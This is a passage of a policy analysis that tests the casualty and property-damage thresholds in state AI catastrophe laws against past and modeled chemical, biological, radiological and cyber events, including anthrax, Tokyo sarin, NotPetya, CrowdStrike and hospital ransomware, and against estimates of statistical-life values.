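Federal agencies have recently disagreed about when to price deaths. On January 12, 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a final rule without putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* (Reilly, 2026) calls this a major break from precedent. For about 30 years, the agency had valued a statistical life at around $11.7 million, adjusted for inflation, according to The Independent's *Trump team accused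 of lowering the value of a human life* (2026).

The EPA's stated reason was that its benefit estimates were too uncertain, according to ABC News' *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution* (2026). Its objection seems to concern the models that link pollution to health more than the VSL itself. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* quotes the agency as saying it would stop until it was "confident enough in the modeling to properly monetize those impacts". Administrator Lee Zeldin replied to critics that the EPA would still consider lives saved when setting pollution limits. In Carrier Management (2026), Viscusi called assigning zero value to expected lives saved "unprecedented" and said the affected rules accounted for most of the mortality benefits of recent EPA regulation.

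In April 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued reducing risks to children at twice the adult rate, or $26 million per statistical life, as a check on its main results. It withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026, and returned to a single value for all ages. In its Federal Register notice, the commission criticized the evidence, which came from only four surveys, and pointed out that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday. It also wanted to match other agencies' methods, and a February 2025 executive order had made it subject to OMB's guidance.

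Changing the value assigned to each death could decide whether an event counts as a catastrophe under a rule that adds deaths to damage. Forty children's deaths come to $1.04 billion at $26 million each, but $520 million at half that value. The value makes no difference under the state laws, because 40 deaths are below their threshold.

The EPA's decision points to an advantage of separate limits for deaths and dollars. The limit on deaths applies whether or not an agency has put a price on life. Suppose a pollution rule costs companies $500 million a year and prevents 60 deaths. At $11.7 million each, preventing those deaths is worth $702 million, more than the rule costs. If the agency leaves the deaths unpriced, the dollar total includes only the $500 million cost, even if the 60 lives appear elsewhere in the analysis. California's threshold would still cover an attack that killed 60 people.

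## Chemical, biological and radiological events measured in deaths and in dollars

California, New York and Illinois now share a catastrophe threshold with two limits, 50 people and $1 billion of property damage. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway would probably have met this threshold, but the 2001 anthrax letters probably would not have. Neither attack involved AI, so the three states' laws could not have applied. Comparing the harm with the limits still shows how much the result depends on what investigators count.

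### The 2001 anthrax letters

In 2001 someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to addresses in Florida, New Jersey, New York and the Washington area. At least 22 people developed anthrax and five of them died, according to *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Methyl Bromide*, a study of how to decontaminate buildings. Even if all 17 survivors count as seriously injured, the deaths and injuries add up to less than half the number the laws require.

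The same study estimates that the cleanup cost about $320 million. It took more than three years, according to *Anthrax revisited*, a later review. Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012) attributes the $320 million figure to researchers at Concordia University in Montreal, who found that the authorities had searched 26 buildings for spores and cleaned seven. *Effect of inoculation method on the determination of decontamination efficacy* cites Ketra Schmitt of Concordia and Nicholas Zacchia for a lower figure of more than $290 million, which covers only decontamination. The two figures seem to come from the same research and to cover different costs, so they are probably not independent estimates.

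*Medical Spending for the 2001 Anthrax Letter Attacks* (Zacchia and Schmitt, 2018) estimates that medical care added about $177 million to the cost of the attacks, using actual costs where available and a model for the rest. The largest share went to people who sought preventive treatment without any sign of contact with the letters.

Cleanup and medical care together come to about $497 million, though higher estimates of the two approach $1 billion. Even the higher total would probably fall short of the property limit, because medical treatment isn't damage to property. Cleaning a contaminated building very probably counts as property damage, since the spores made it unusable, but searching a building that turns out to be clean is harder to describe that way. If the $320 million is in prices of the time, the same work would cost closer to $600 million now, because US consumer prices have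 risen by roughly 80 percent since 2001.

The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million, so preventing the five deaths would be worth $71 million. The cleanup cost more than four times that amount.

### The 1995 Tokyo subway attack

On March 20, 1995, members of the sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, counts 12 deaths, 54 severe injuries, 980 people moderately affected and more than 5,000 who sought medical help. *Modelling Mass Casualty Decontamination Systems Informed by Field Exercise Data* reports 12 deaths and about 5,500 people ill. According to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*, the Tokyo police reported 13 deaths and 6,226 injury claims.

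The deaths alone fall far short of 50, so whether the attack meets the threshold in California's act depends on the meaning of "seriously injured", which the act does not define. If the phrase covers the 54 people whom Byers classes as severely injured, the total is 66 and the attack meets the threshold. If a court excluded 16 of the 54, the total would be exactly 50, and the act requires more than 50. If the phrase also covers the moderately affected, the total is 1,046, more than 20 times the threshold. OpenAI's governance framework uses a figure of 50 fatalities, so it would exclude the attack however the injuries were classed.

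Doctors may not be able to tell within days how serious a nerve agent injury is. The study of survivors began five years after the attack, ran for ten years, and still found effects. A company with 72 hours to report would have to rely on the first diagnoses.

The injuries can be priced by matching Byers's groups to the federal injury scale by name, with "severe" as level 4 and "moderate" as level 2. The 12 deaths then come to $170 million, the severe injuries to $204 million and the moderate ones to about $650 million. The total is just over $1 billion, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the people with moderate symptoms, who would not count under a strict reading of California's law. The match is loose because the federal agency that published these values uses them for crash injuries, not poisoning.

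### A modeled attack on two ports

A radiological attack could do billions of dollars of damage and kill few people or none. In *A Risk and Economic Analysis of Dirty Bomb Attacks*, Rosoff and von Winterfeldt (2007) modeled an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach with a "dirty bomb", an explosive that scatters radioactive material. They estimated the consequences for medium and high levels of radioactivity and described their estimated ranges as preliminary.

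| Consequence | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the blast and acute radiation | 0–10 | 0–50 |
| Deaths from later cancers | 0–20 | 0–1,000 |
| Port closure and related business losses | Up to $200 million | $30–100 billion |
| Evacuation | Negligible | $10–100 million |
| Business losses in the contaminated area | Negligible | $1–3 billion |
| Fall in property values | Negligible | $100–200 million |
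| Decontamination | $10–100 million | $10–100 billion |

The medium case falls below both limits, with at most 30 deaths and $300 million of losses. The estimates leave out people who are injured and survive, so a bad enough blast could change this. In the high case, the blast and acute radiation kill at most 50 people, again one fewer than the casualty limit requires, so whether the case meets that limit could depend on the cancers.

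Rosoff and von Winterfeldt estimated those cancers by assuming that each unit of radiation adds the same risk, however small the dose. For the high case, they calculated at most 500 cancers from the first four days of exposure and assumed about as many again from material on the ground during the first year. They chose cautious assumptions and expected the real number to be much lower. Casualties are usually easier to establish than damage, but radiation is an exception because the cancers it causes can't be counted individually, as deaths from a nerve agent can. If a million people each face an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of cancer, about 100 more of them will get it, but doctors can't tell those 100 from the hundreds of thousands who would have had it anyway.

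Losses in the high case total $41 billion to $203 billion. Losses from a closed port are business interruption, which the state laws probably exclude, but decontamination alone would cost at least ten times the property limit.

That cleanup cost depends on a government decision as well as on the attack. Rosoff and von Winterfeldt cite an estimate in the trillions of dollars, which assumes that officials would apply the Environmental Protection Agency's limit of 15 millirem a year and send the waste to specialized sites. (The average person receives a radiation dose of about 300 millirem a year from background sources.) With a limit of 100 millirem and disposal at closer to landfill prices, the cost could fall by a factor of 1,000. Cleaning up the same contamination would then cost $1 billion, which is California's damage threshold, instead of $1 trillion.

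The cost of closing the ports also rises unevenly. A 15-day closure would cost about $300 million, because most ships would simply wait. A 120-day closure, eight times as long, would cost $63 billion, or 210 times as much, because businesses across the country would run out of parts and goods. A full year would cost $252 billion. These figures don't fit the table, where the range for closure stops at $100 billion, and the study does not explain the difference. If "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion, only the year-long closure would by itself reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. How long the ports stayed shut would depend partly on when officials declared them safe and whether dock workers agreed to return.

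Other estimates of such attacks run to tens of billions of dollars. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Dirty’ Bomb’s Impact Studied* (2004) cites an earlier estimate, for the same two ports, of a $34 billion loss to the national economy. Researchers at CREATE, a University of Southern California center that studies the economics of terrorism, modeled an attack on the financial district of downtown Los Angeles. They estimated that it would cost nearly $16 billion over a decade, mostly because people would remain afraid of the area.

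### What a pandemic costs

Although COVID-19 was not a weapons attack, economists have estimated its cost in enough detail to show how a large biological event affects both the deaths and the economic damage counted in a threshold. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) puts the total for the United States at more than $16 trillion, or about 90 percent of annual GDP. That estimate assumes, optimistically, that the country would largely contain the virus by the fall of 2021.

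Slightly less than half of the total is lost output. Cutler and Summers took it from the gap between two official forecasts of the US economy up to 2030, one made before the pandemic and one during it. The rest is monetized harm to health, in three parts:

- They forecast 625,000 deaths and valued each at $7 million, for $4.4 trillion.
- They expected 3.2 million people to survive a severe case, a third of them with lasting complications that cost 35 percent of their quality of life. At the same $7 million per life, that is $2.6 trillion.
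- They counted 79 million more adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression, at $20,000 each for one year, which makes $1.6 trillion.

The value of $7 million per death was deliberately low. At the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million, the deaths alone would come to $8.9 trillion, more than the lost output.

Eighteen months later, IFP's *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) estimated the same total of about $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion, although nearly all the components of that total had changed.

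| Part of the cost | Cutler and Summers, 2020 | IFP, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | $7.6 trillion | $1.3–2.4 trillion |
| Deaths | $4.4 trillion | $3.3–6.5 trillion |
| Lasting illness | $2.6 trillion | $0.8–2.9 trillion |
| Mental health | $1.6 trillion | $2.3–6.3 trillion |
| Lost education | Not included | $0.8–1.7 trillion |
| Cost of relief programs | Not included | $1.0–1.9 trillion |

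The economy recovered much faster than the 2020 forecast assumed, partly because of government spending, so its figure for lost output was three to six times too high. Its forecast of deaths was too low by about a factor of two. IFP expected 1.1 million to 1.4 million deaths, but the dollar value it put on them is not much higher than the forecast's, because it valued the years of life lost instead of using one value per death. Since many victims were old, this works out to roughly $3 million to $4.6 million per death. The two totals agree largely because these differences cancel out, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

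None of these parts is property damage. The virus left factories and offices intact, so a pandemic that cost $16 trillion might add almost nothing toward the dollar threshold in the state laws. Its deaths would exceed the casualty threshold thousands of times over if a court treated the whole outbreak as a single incident.

### Direct harm and the cost of response

| Event | Killed | Injured or ill | Cost, and what it covers | More than 50 people or $1 billion? |
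|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | At least 17 | About $497 million: cleanup and medical care | Probably not |
| Tokyo sarin, 1995 | 12 or 13 | 54 severely, 980 moderately | Makes no difference to the result | Yes, if the severe injuries count as serious |
| Port attack, medium (modeled) | 0–30 | Not estimated | $10–300 million: closure and cleanup | No, on these estimates |
| Port attack, high (modeled) | 0–1,050 | Not estimated | $41–203 billion: mostly closure and cleanup | Yes, on cleanup costs |
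| COVID-19, United States | 1.1–1.4 million (2022 estimate) | Tens of millions | About $16 trillion: lost output, death and illness | Yes, on deaths |

Deaths and costs don't rise together, even among the weapons. The anthrax letters cost about $100 million for each person they killed. The high case at the ports could cost more than 80 times as much as the letters without killing anyone. In the pandemic, lost output was about $1 million to $2 million per death, on IFP's figures. A single exchange rate, whether the states' $20 million per death or OpenAI's $100 million, can't fit all of these events.

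The ratio varies so much because most of the cost in the weapons cases comes from the response. Direct harm is what the agent does to people and to the things it touches. Response costs are what everyone else then spends or gives up by searching buildings, treating people who were never exposed, closing a port, or avoiding a district for years. Cleanup falls between the two because it repairs direct damage, but officials decide how thorough it has to be.

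Response costs seem worth counting in a severity threshold when the law asks developers to look ahead, because they are real losses and anyone who contaminates a port can expect it to close. A radiological attack that kills no one but shuts two major ports for four months is a disaster, yet the state laws cover it only because the cleanup is also expensive. There is still a good case for leaving response costs out. They depend on how frightened people are and how cautious officials choose to be, so including them could make a small attack count as a catastrophe.

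Response costs also matter because spending money can prevent deaths. Suppose an attack exposes a large crowd to a disease that will kill 60 people without treatment. The authorities give antibiotics to 100,000 people at $2,000 each, and only ten die. The $200 million spent on treatment isn't property damage, so the attack now falls below both the death limit and the damage limit. Adding deaths and response costs together works better. At $14.2 million per death, the total falls from $852 million to $342 million, which reflects both the lives saved and the cost of saving them. Neither method reflects the fact that the attackers, and any AI model that helped them, were just as dangerous in both cases.

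### How AI studies measure biological harm

Researchers who study whether AI makes biological attacks more likely mostly measure harm in deaths, with thresholds far above 50. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The survey asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect this before 2030, but the institute found that an OpenAI model had already done it by April 2025.

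In the survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

A limit of 100,000 deaths is 2,000 times the states' casualty limit. The anthrax letters and the Tokyo attack both fell far short of it, so the forecasts do not directly estimate how often attacks of that size might happen. A disease that killed a country's cattle but no people could cost billions of dollars without counting toward the limit, although the dead cattle would be property damage under the state laws.

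The choice of death threshold can change which forecasters seem more worried. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes an earlier tournament in which specialists in biological risk predicted more bioweapon attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than generalist forecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is unusual in giving a dollar figure as well as a death count. Righetti estimated the yearly risk that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. He calculated that this risk would rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent a year if AI systems became good enough at coaching people in the laboratory and in planning. Averaged over all years, including those without an epidemic, the increase adds about 12,000 deaths a year. His main results count only deaths, but he acknowledges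 that epidemics also cause illness, economic losses and lost schooling. He combined economic damage with the value of a statistical life to get a figure of roughly $100 billion a year.

Righetti concludes that AI with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he puts at $100 billion. OpenAI's wording is "hundreds of billions of dollars", so his estimate of the financial damage is arguably too low to qualify. His estimate of deaths easily qualifies, since the definition requires only thousands. He also compares an average over many years with a definition that ignores probability. Under that definition, an epidemic of the size he considers typical, about 2.5 million deaths, would be severe harm however unlikely it was.

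His dollar figure amounts to about $8.3 million per death, even with economic damage included. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a web summary of the same research, gives about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion, or $12 million per death. At $14.2 million per death, 12,000 deaths would come to $170 billion before any economic damage.

Some researchers doubt that the evidence can support estimates like these. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on whether AI increases biological risk and found it young, often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness. The later 2025 result on laboratory troubleshooting weakens this objection for the models' abilities, but the objection still applies to converting a test score into a number of deaths. Righetti notes that no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, and he had to estimate how many people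 would try from data such as how often people attempt to assassinate US presidents. With AI coaching, his 90 percent range for expected deaths is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, a factor of about 250. The prices per death in the two versions of his study differ by a factor of less than 1.5, so a better price would do little to narrow the estimate.

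## Cyberattacks and software failures: large losses, few recorded deaths, disputed estimates

Large cyber incidents usually produce a loss estimate and no death toll. A US government assessment put the damage from the 2017 NotPetya attack at more than $10 billion. A faulty software update in July 2024 cost large American companies about $5.4 billion, and a 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy about £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion). Each figure exceeds the $1 billion threshold in the three state laws, but those laws count only property damage, and much of the estimated loss is income that companies missed while their computers or factories stood idle. No frontier model was involved in any of the three events, so they can only illustrate how the thresholds would treat such losses.

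### NotPetya

In June 2017 malicious software spread from a small Ukrainian software company to businesses around the world. Like ransomware, it scrambled files and demanded payment, but victims who paid could not recover their data. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military in a statement that described the damage only as "billions of dollars" (Insurance Journal, 2018).

The more precise figure comes from a WIRED passage that Xanni (2018) reposted. WIRED reported a White House assessment of more than $10 billion, which Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to the magazine. The passage doesn't include which losses were counted or how.

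The losses that companies announced themselves add up to much less than $10 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* cites a total of $1.2 billion from the security company Cybereason, which added up all the losses companies had reported by late 2017. Later figures from six of the largest victims total about $2.3 billion. Some gap is to be expected, since private firms and Ukrainian government offices had no shareholders to inform, but more than three-quarters of the $10 billion has no public breakdown.

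The $10 billion total conflicts with another published figure. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security company ESET as saying that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. If both figures were right, the rest of the world lost about $2 billion, which is less than those six companies alone lost, and Ukraine lost about $8 billion, or roughly 7 percent of its annual output. ESET's percentage is more likely a share of infected computers than of financial losses.

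Under the state laws, NotPetya would reach the $1 billion threshold only if at least a tenth of its $10 billion in losses was property damage. The data and software it destroyed very probably count as intangible property. If property damage made up one twenty-fifth of the losses, as in the halted factory, it would total only $400 million. The true share was probably higher, because NotPetya wiped systems rather than just pausing them. But the shipping company Maersk, for example, reported lost revenue and cleanup costs as a single sum of $200 million to $300 million, so outsiders can't separate the two.

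The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion in losses from the NotPetya attack under property insurance policies that expressly covered the corruption of computer data and software. Its insurers refused to pay, mainly because the policies excluded acts of war, and Merck sued. In May 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled in *Merck v. Ace American Insurance* that this exclusion did not apply to NotPetya. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

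The case supports the argument that wiped data is damaged property, since sophisticated companies had written that into a contract. It gives much less support for counting lost income, which insurers cover under separate terms that California's act lacks. The court did not have to decide whether data is property in general, because the policies already covered data.

Merck's own figures for its losses varied widely. The company reported about $300 million for one quarter of 2017 and expected a similar amount in the next, or about $600 million in all. A later public figure was $870 million, and the insurance claim was $1.4 billion. Merck's losses alone would exceed California's limit if the whole claim counted as property damage, but not if more than $400 million of it was lost production.

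### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty update. Airlines grounded planes and businesses closed.

Five days later Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages, published *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). It estimates the direct financial loss of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, at $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. The average loss was $44 million per company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. This average apparently covers only the companies that the outage hit, since $5.4 billion divided by $44 million gives about 123 companies. Health care had the largest total loss, at $1.94 billion, according to CIO Dive.

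The estimate leaves out smaller companies, foreign companies, governments, and people who missed flights or hospital appointments. A worldwide total would therefore be higher, but Parametrix produced its figure with a model in the first week rather than by adding up losses that companies had reported. Parametrix also has a commercial interest in the subject, since a large uninsured loss helps promote outage insurance.

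Insurers' losses were far smaller. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that insurance would cover 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many companies bear the first part of any loss themselves and have policies with low payout limits. Fortune (2024) reported that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter forecast insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion, and the analytics firm CyberCube forecast $400 million to $1.5 billion.

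Almost none of the $5.4 billion would count as property damage. The crashed computers worked again once technicians had removed the faulty file, and most of the data survived. Property damage would have to make up nearly a fifth of the loss to reach the states' limit. The state laws would exclude a similar failure in any case, because an ordinary software fault is not among the types of conduct they list.

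### Jaguar Land Rover and the Cyber Monitoring Centre

In late August 2025, hackers broke into Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). The company said it responded by "proactively shutting down our systems" (Insurance Times, 2025). Its factories stood idle for about five weeks from September 1, and the stoppage spread to suppliers and dealers.

The estimate of £1.9 billion comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that rates cyber incidents. The Centre put the range at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organizations (Wells, 2025). It used public financial data, sales volumes and supplier information, but had no confirmed operational data from JLR (Plant Services, *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion*, 2025). Most of the total was lost manufacturing output at JLR and its suppliers.

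Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* cites analysts who put the losses at about £50 million a week, or £250 million over five weeks. That is less than a seventh of the Centre's figure. The analysts may have looked only at the company, while the Centre also counted thousands of other businesses and the slow return to full production. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support JLR's suppliers, but this sum doesn't belong in a loss estimate because a guarantee costs the government nothing unless the borrower fails to repay.

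JLR's case is the least likely of the three to meet a property limit. Damaged property would have to account for 40 percent of the $2.5 billion, and the company had switched off its own systems before the attackers could do more harm. The Centre warned that its figure could rise if the attack had significantly damaged operational technology, the computers that run machines in a plant, which suggests that its main estimate assumed little such damage.

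The Centre uses its estimates to rate events from Category 1 to Category 5, much as hurricanes are rated. The rating depends on the financial loss in the United Kingdom and the number of British organizations affected. (Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* describes the second measure as people.) According to IT Brew (2025), the loss includes business interruption, response costs and extortion payments, but not regulators' fines or goodwill payments to customers. An event is a Category 5 if it affects more than 136,000 organizations and causes more than £5 billion in losses. The JLR attack was a Category 3, and NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025) places it in the band from £1 billion to £5 billion.

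A committee of experts makes the final decision. Wired-Gov's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched* lists four steps, ideally completed within 30 days: initial review, data collection, modeling and categorization. The Centre published its result for JLR on October 22, 51 days after production stopped, and could still give only a range.

In *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, Leiserson (2025) urges policymakers in the United States and elsewhere to copy the Centre. Such an independent body would fill a gap in the state laws, which don't specify who should estimate the damage. But it would have to publish a separate figure for property damage, because a Category 3 rating based on lost output is almost no help in determining whether an event meets California's threshold.

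The scale also does not count casualties. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs medical tests for London hospitals, and at least two patients suffered long-term or permanent damage to their health, according to the security company Trend Micro. Computer Weekly reports that when the Centre tried its scale on past events, it rated the CrowdStrike outage above the Synnovis attack. That order is reasonable for financial loss, but the scale would also rank an attack on a group of hospitals that killed 60 patients and cost £90 million below an attack that killed nobody and cost £2 billion.

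### The three losses under a property limit

| | NotPetya, 2017 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | More than $10 billion | $5.4 billion | £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) |
| Source | White House assessment, reported by WIRED | Parametrix | Cyber Monitoring Centre |
| Method | Not explained in WIRED's passage | Model of direct losses | Model based on public data |
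| Whose losses | Victims worldwide | Fortune 500 without Microsoft | UK economy |
| Share that would have to be property damage to reach $1 billion | 10 percent | 19 percent | 40 percent |
| Over $1 billion of property damage? | Possibly | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

If the laws counted all economic loss, each event's losses would be at least double the dollar limit. None comes close to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, since even NotPetya caused only about $10 billion in losses, a twentieth of $200 billion.

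A property limit therefore excludes the typical large cyber incident, in which a company stops working for days or weeks and then recovers. Legislators might want this result, because lost income depends heavily on how well a victim prepared, and a state may not want to hear about every long outage. However, a reader who compares the acts' $1 billion limit with the published cost of a famous attack will think the limit is much easier to reach than it is.

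### Why the estimates are uneven

Researchers often use surveys to estimate national losses from cybercrime, and a handful of answers can determine the result. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, gives the example of a survey of 1,000 people in a population of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so if one claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $10 billion to the national total, as much as NotPetya is said to have cost.

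Errors of this kind don't cancel out, because a respondent who lost nothing can exaggerate by any amount, but nobody can report a loss below zero. Florêncio and Herley found that in many surveys most of the estimate came from a handful of unverified answers, sometimes only one or two.

A survey can also underestimate losses by missing the worst-hit victims. KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks*, which the British government commissioned, systematically reviewed earlier research, modeled costs by firm size and attack type, and compared its results with other estimates. According to a UK Government summary, KPMG estimated that a significant attack, meaning one that costs at least £500, costs a business almost £195,000 on average. The yearly total is £14.7 billion, which implies about 75,000 such attacks a year.

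The attack on JLR cost as much as nearly 10,000 of KPMG's average attacks and equals 13 percent of the yearly total. Few samples of British businesses would include a victim of that size. If one did, scaling up the victim's answer would make the total far too high, while dropping it as an outlier would leave out one of the largest losses of the year.

Some losses are hard to value even with full information. The loss from a stolen design, for example, depends on what a competitor later does with the copy. The same government summary cites a separate study in which Alma Economics estimated that attempts to steal intellectual property cost the United Kingdom between £1 billion and £8.5 billion in 2024. A $1 billion limit would fall just below that range.

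Delayed sales cause a different error. Suppose a carmaker normally sells 5,000 cars a week and stops production for five weeks. An analyst who values all 25,000 missing cars will overstate the loss if many customers wait. If the factory later makes up 15,000 of them with overtime, the loss is the profit on 10,000 cars plus the overtime pay. Nobody knows how many cars the factory will make up during the shutdown, when the press and the government most want a figure. Small suppliers complicate the estimate further, because one that goes bankrupt in the third week can't make up its sales later.

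Analysts can also easily overstate economic loss by adding up victims' lost revenue. If an outage stops one airline and its passengers buy tickets from another, part of the first airline's loss is the second one's gain.

Insurance payments are a poor guide to the total loss, even though someone has checked each claim. Forecasts of insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage by Guy Carpenter and CyberCube together ranged from $300 million to $1.5 billion. If insurance covered 10 to 20 percent of the loss, the total could be anywhere from $1.5 billion to $15 billion. Guy Carpenter also estimated that the outage affected fewer than 1 percent of the companies with cyber insurance, so the insured victims may not resemble the other victims.

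Confidentiality affects all of these methods. A private company may disclose nothing about a large loss. A listed company has to tell its shareholders, but it can choose how to divide the loss between repairs and lost sales, and that division matters more than the total for a property-damage threshold.

### Deaths in hospitals under attack

Cyberattacks kill people, but the deaths are usually not recorded as caused by the attack. In 2020 a patient died after ransomware at Düsseldorf's university hospital forced an ambulance to take her to another city. German prosecutors investigated but could not show that the delay had caused her death. Investigations of individual patients will often end the same way, because people in hospitals are already ill.

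*Hacked to Pieces*, a working paper by the University of Minnesota health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, compares large groups of patients instead. The economists built a database of 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021, 74 of which hit a total of 163 hospitals. They linked the attacks to the insurance claims of patients in traditional Medicare. Medicare is the federal program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and in its traditional part the government pays hospitals directly.

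The study focused on patients who were already in the hospital when an attack began, since the hospital could not have chosen them in response to the attack. People who stay longer tend to be sicker, so the study could not simply compare these patients with those who had gone home earlier. It also measured the same difference at hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked, excluding nearby ones that might have taken in diverted patients.

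According to the appendix to the published study, patients still in the comparison hospitals on the date of the attack were 2.77 percentage points more likely to die in the hospital than those who had left in the previous five weeks. At the attacked hospitals, the difference was 3.95 points, and the extra 1.18 points are the estimated effect of the attack. After adjusting for age, illness and treatment, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, in *Hacked to Pieces*, estimated the effect at 1.27 points, against an average death rate of 3.74 percent. A second comparison, with hospitals attacked later, gave 1.40 points.

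These results correspond to the 34 to 38 percent increase in the abstract, which Marginal Revolution reprints in *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Excluding the two biggest attacks made the estimates less certain, but the effect remained about as large. The researchers found no significant increase in deaths at neighboring hospitals.

The best-known figure from this research is the estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, according to SecureWorld (2024). Paubox traces it to an earlier version of the study, in which the estimated increase in the death rate was 0.77 or 1.2 percentage points, depending on the comparison group. Dividing 42 deaths by 0.77 points or 67 deaths by 1.2 points gives roughly 5,500 patients, so the toll probably comes from multiplying these rates by the number of people in the hospital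 when the attacks began. With the higher rates in the published version, the same number of patients would give about 70 to 77 deaths.

The true toll may well have been higher still, because the study leaves out younger patients and the many older Americans whose Medicare coverage comes through private insurers. The range of 42 to 67 also seems to omit patients admitted after an attack had begun. The working version found a smaller increase in deaths among them, but that increase is harder to attribute to the attack because hospitals turned some patients away.

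The study's working version, however, found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving the hospital. Some of the patients who died during an attack may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway, or the longer period may include so many other deaths that they hide a small effect. The finding doesn't refute the study, but the estimate of 42 to 67 covers deaths in the hospital during attacks, and some of those patients might not have lived for years otherwise.

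Even a toll of 77 would not meet the casualty threshold in the state laws, because it covers 74 attacks over six years and the laws require the harm to come from a single incident. If the total was 42 to 67 deaths, the average attack killed less than one Medicare patient, with between a quarter and half a death per attacked hospital. At that rate, the largest attack in the data, which hit 22 hospitals, would have killed six to nine patients. To kill more than 50 Medicare patients, an attack would have to hit about 125 hospitals at once at the higher rate, or about 200 at the lower one. It would take fewer hospitals if the count included patients of all ages.

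An attack of that size is conceivable because one piece of software can serve hundreds of hospitals. As with the cancers in the modeled port attack, statisticians could then estimate the number of extra deaths but not identify the victims. None of the acts specifies whether such an estimate is enough or whether someone has to connect each death to the attack.

The hospital attacks also show how a dollar figure can miss the main harm. McGlave and colleagues calculated that an attack cost the average hospital about $1.5 million in revenue, or roughly $245 million across 163 hospitals. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, 42 to 67 deaths come to $596 million to $951 million, which is two to four times the lost revenue. A lower value for older people's remaining years of life could bring the two sums close together. But the revenue figure overstates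 the loss to the economy, because nearby hospitals treated most of the diverted patients and were paid for it. It also excludes the cost of repairs and investigations.

The evidence on deaths is thin and comes mostly from this one team. According to TechTarget, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported in October 2021 that disruptions from cyberattacks on hospitals correlated with loss of life. A correlation during a pandemic is weaker evidence than the Minnesota design. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) describes a study the university announced in July 2026, which will cover rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. Such hospitals often have little money in reserve, so an attack could harm patients long after the computers work again.

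### Modeling AI cyber risk in dollars

Researchers who estimate how much AI adds to cyber risk mostly measure harm in money, while those who study biological risk mostly count deaths. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, measured harm in money in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which presents nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. Human experts and language models imitating experts supplied the estimates, based partly on AI systems' scores in tests of hacking skill.

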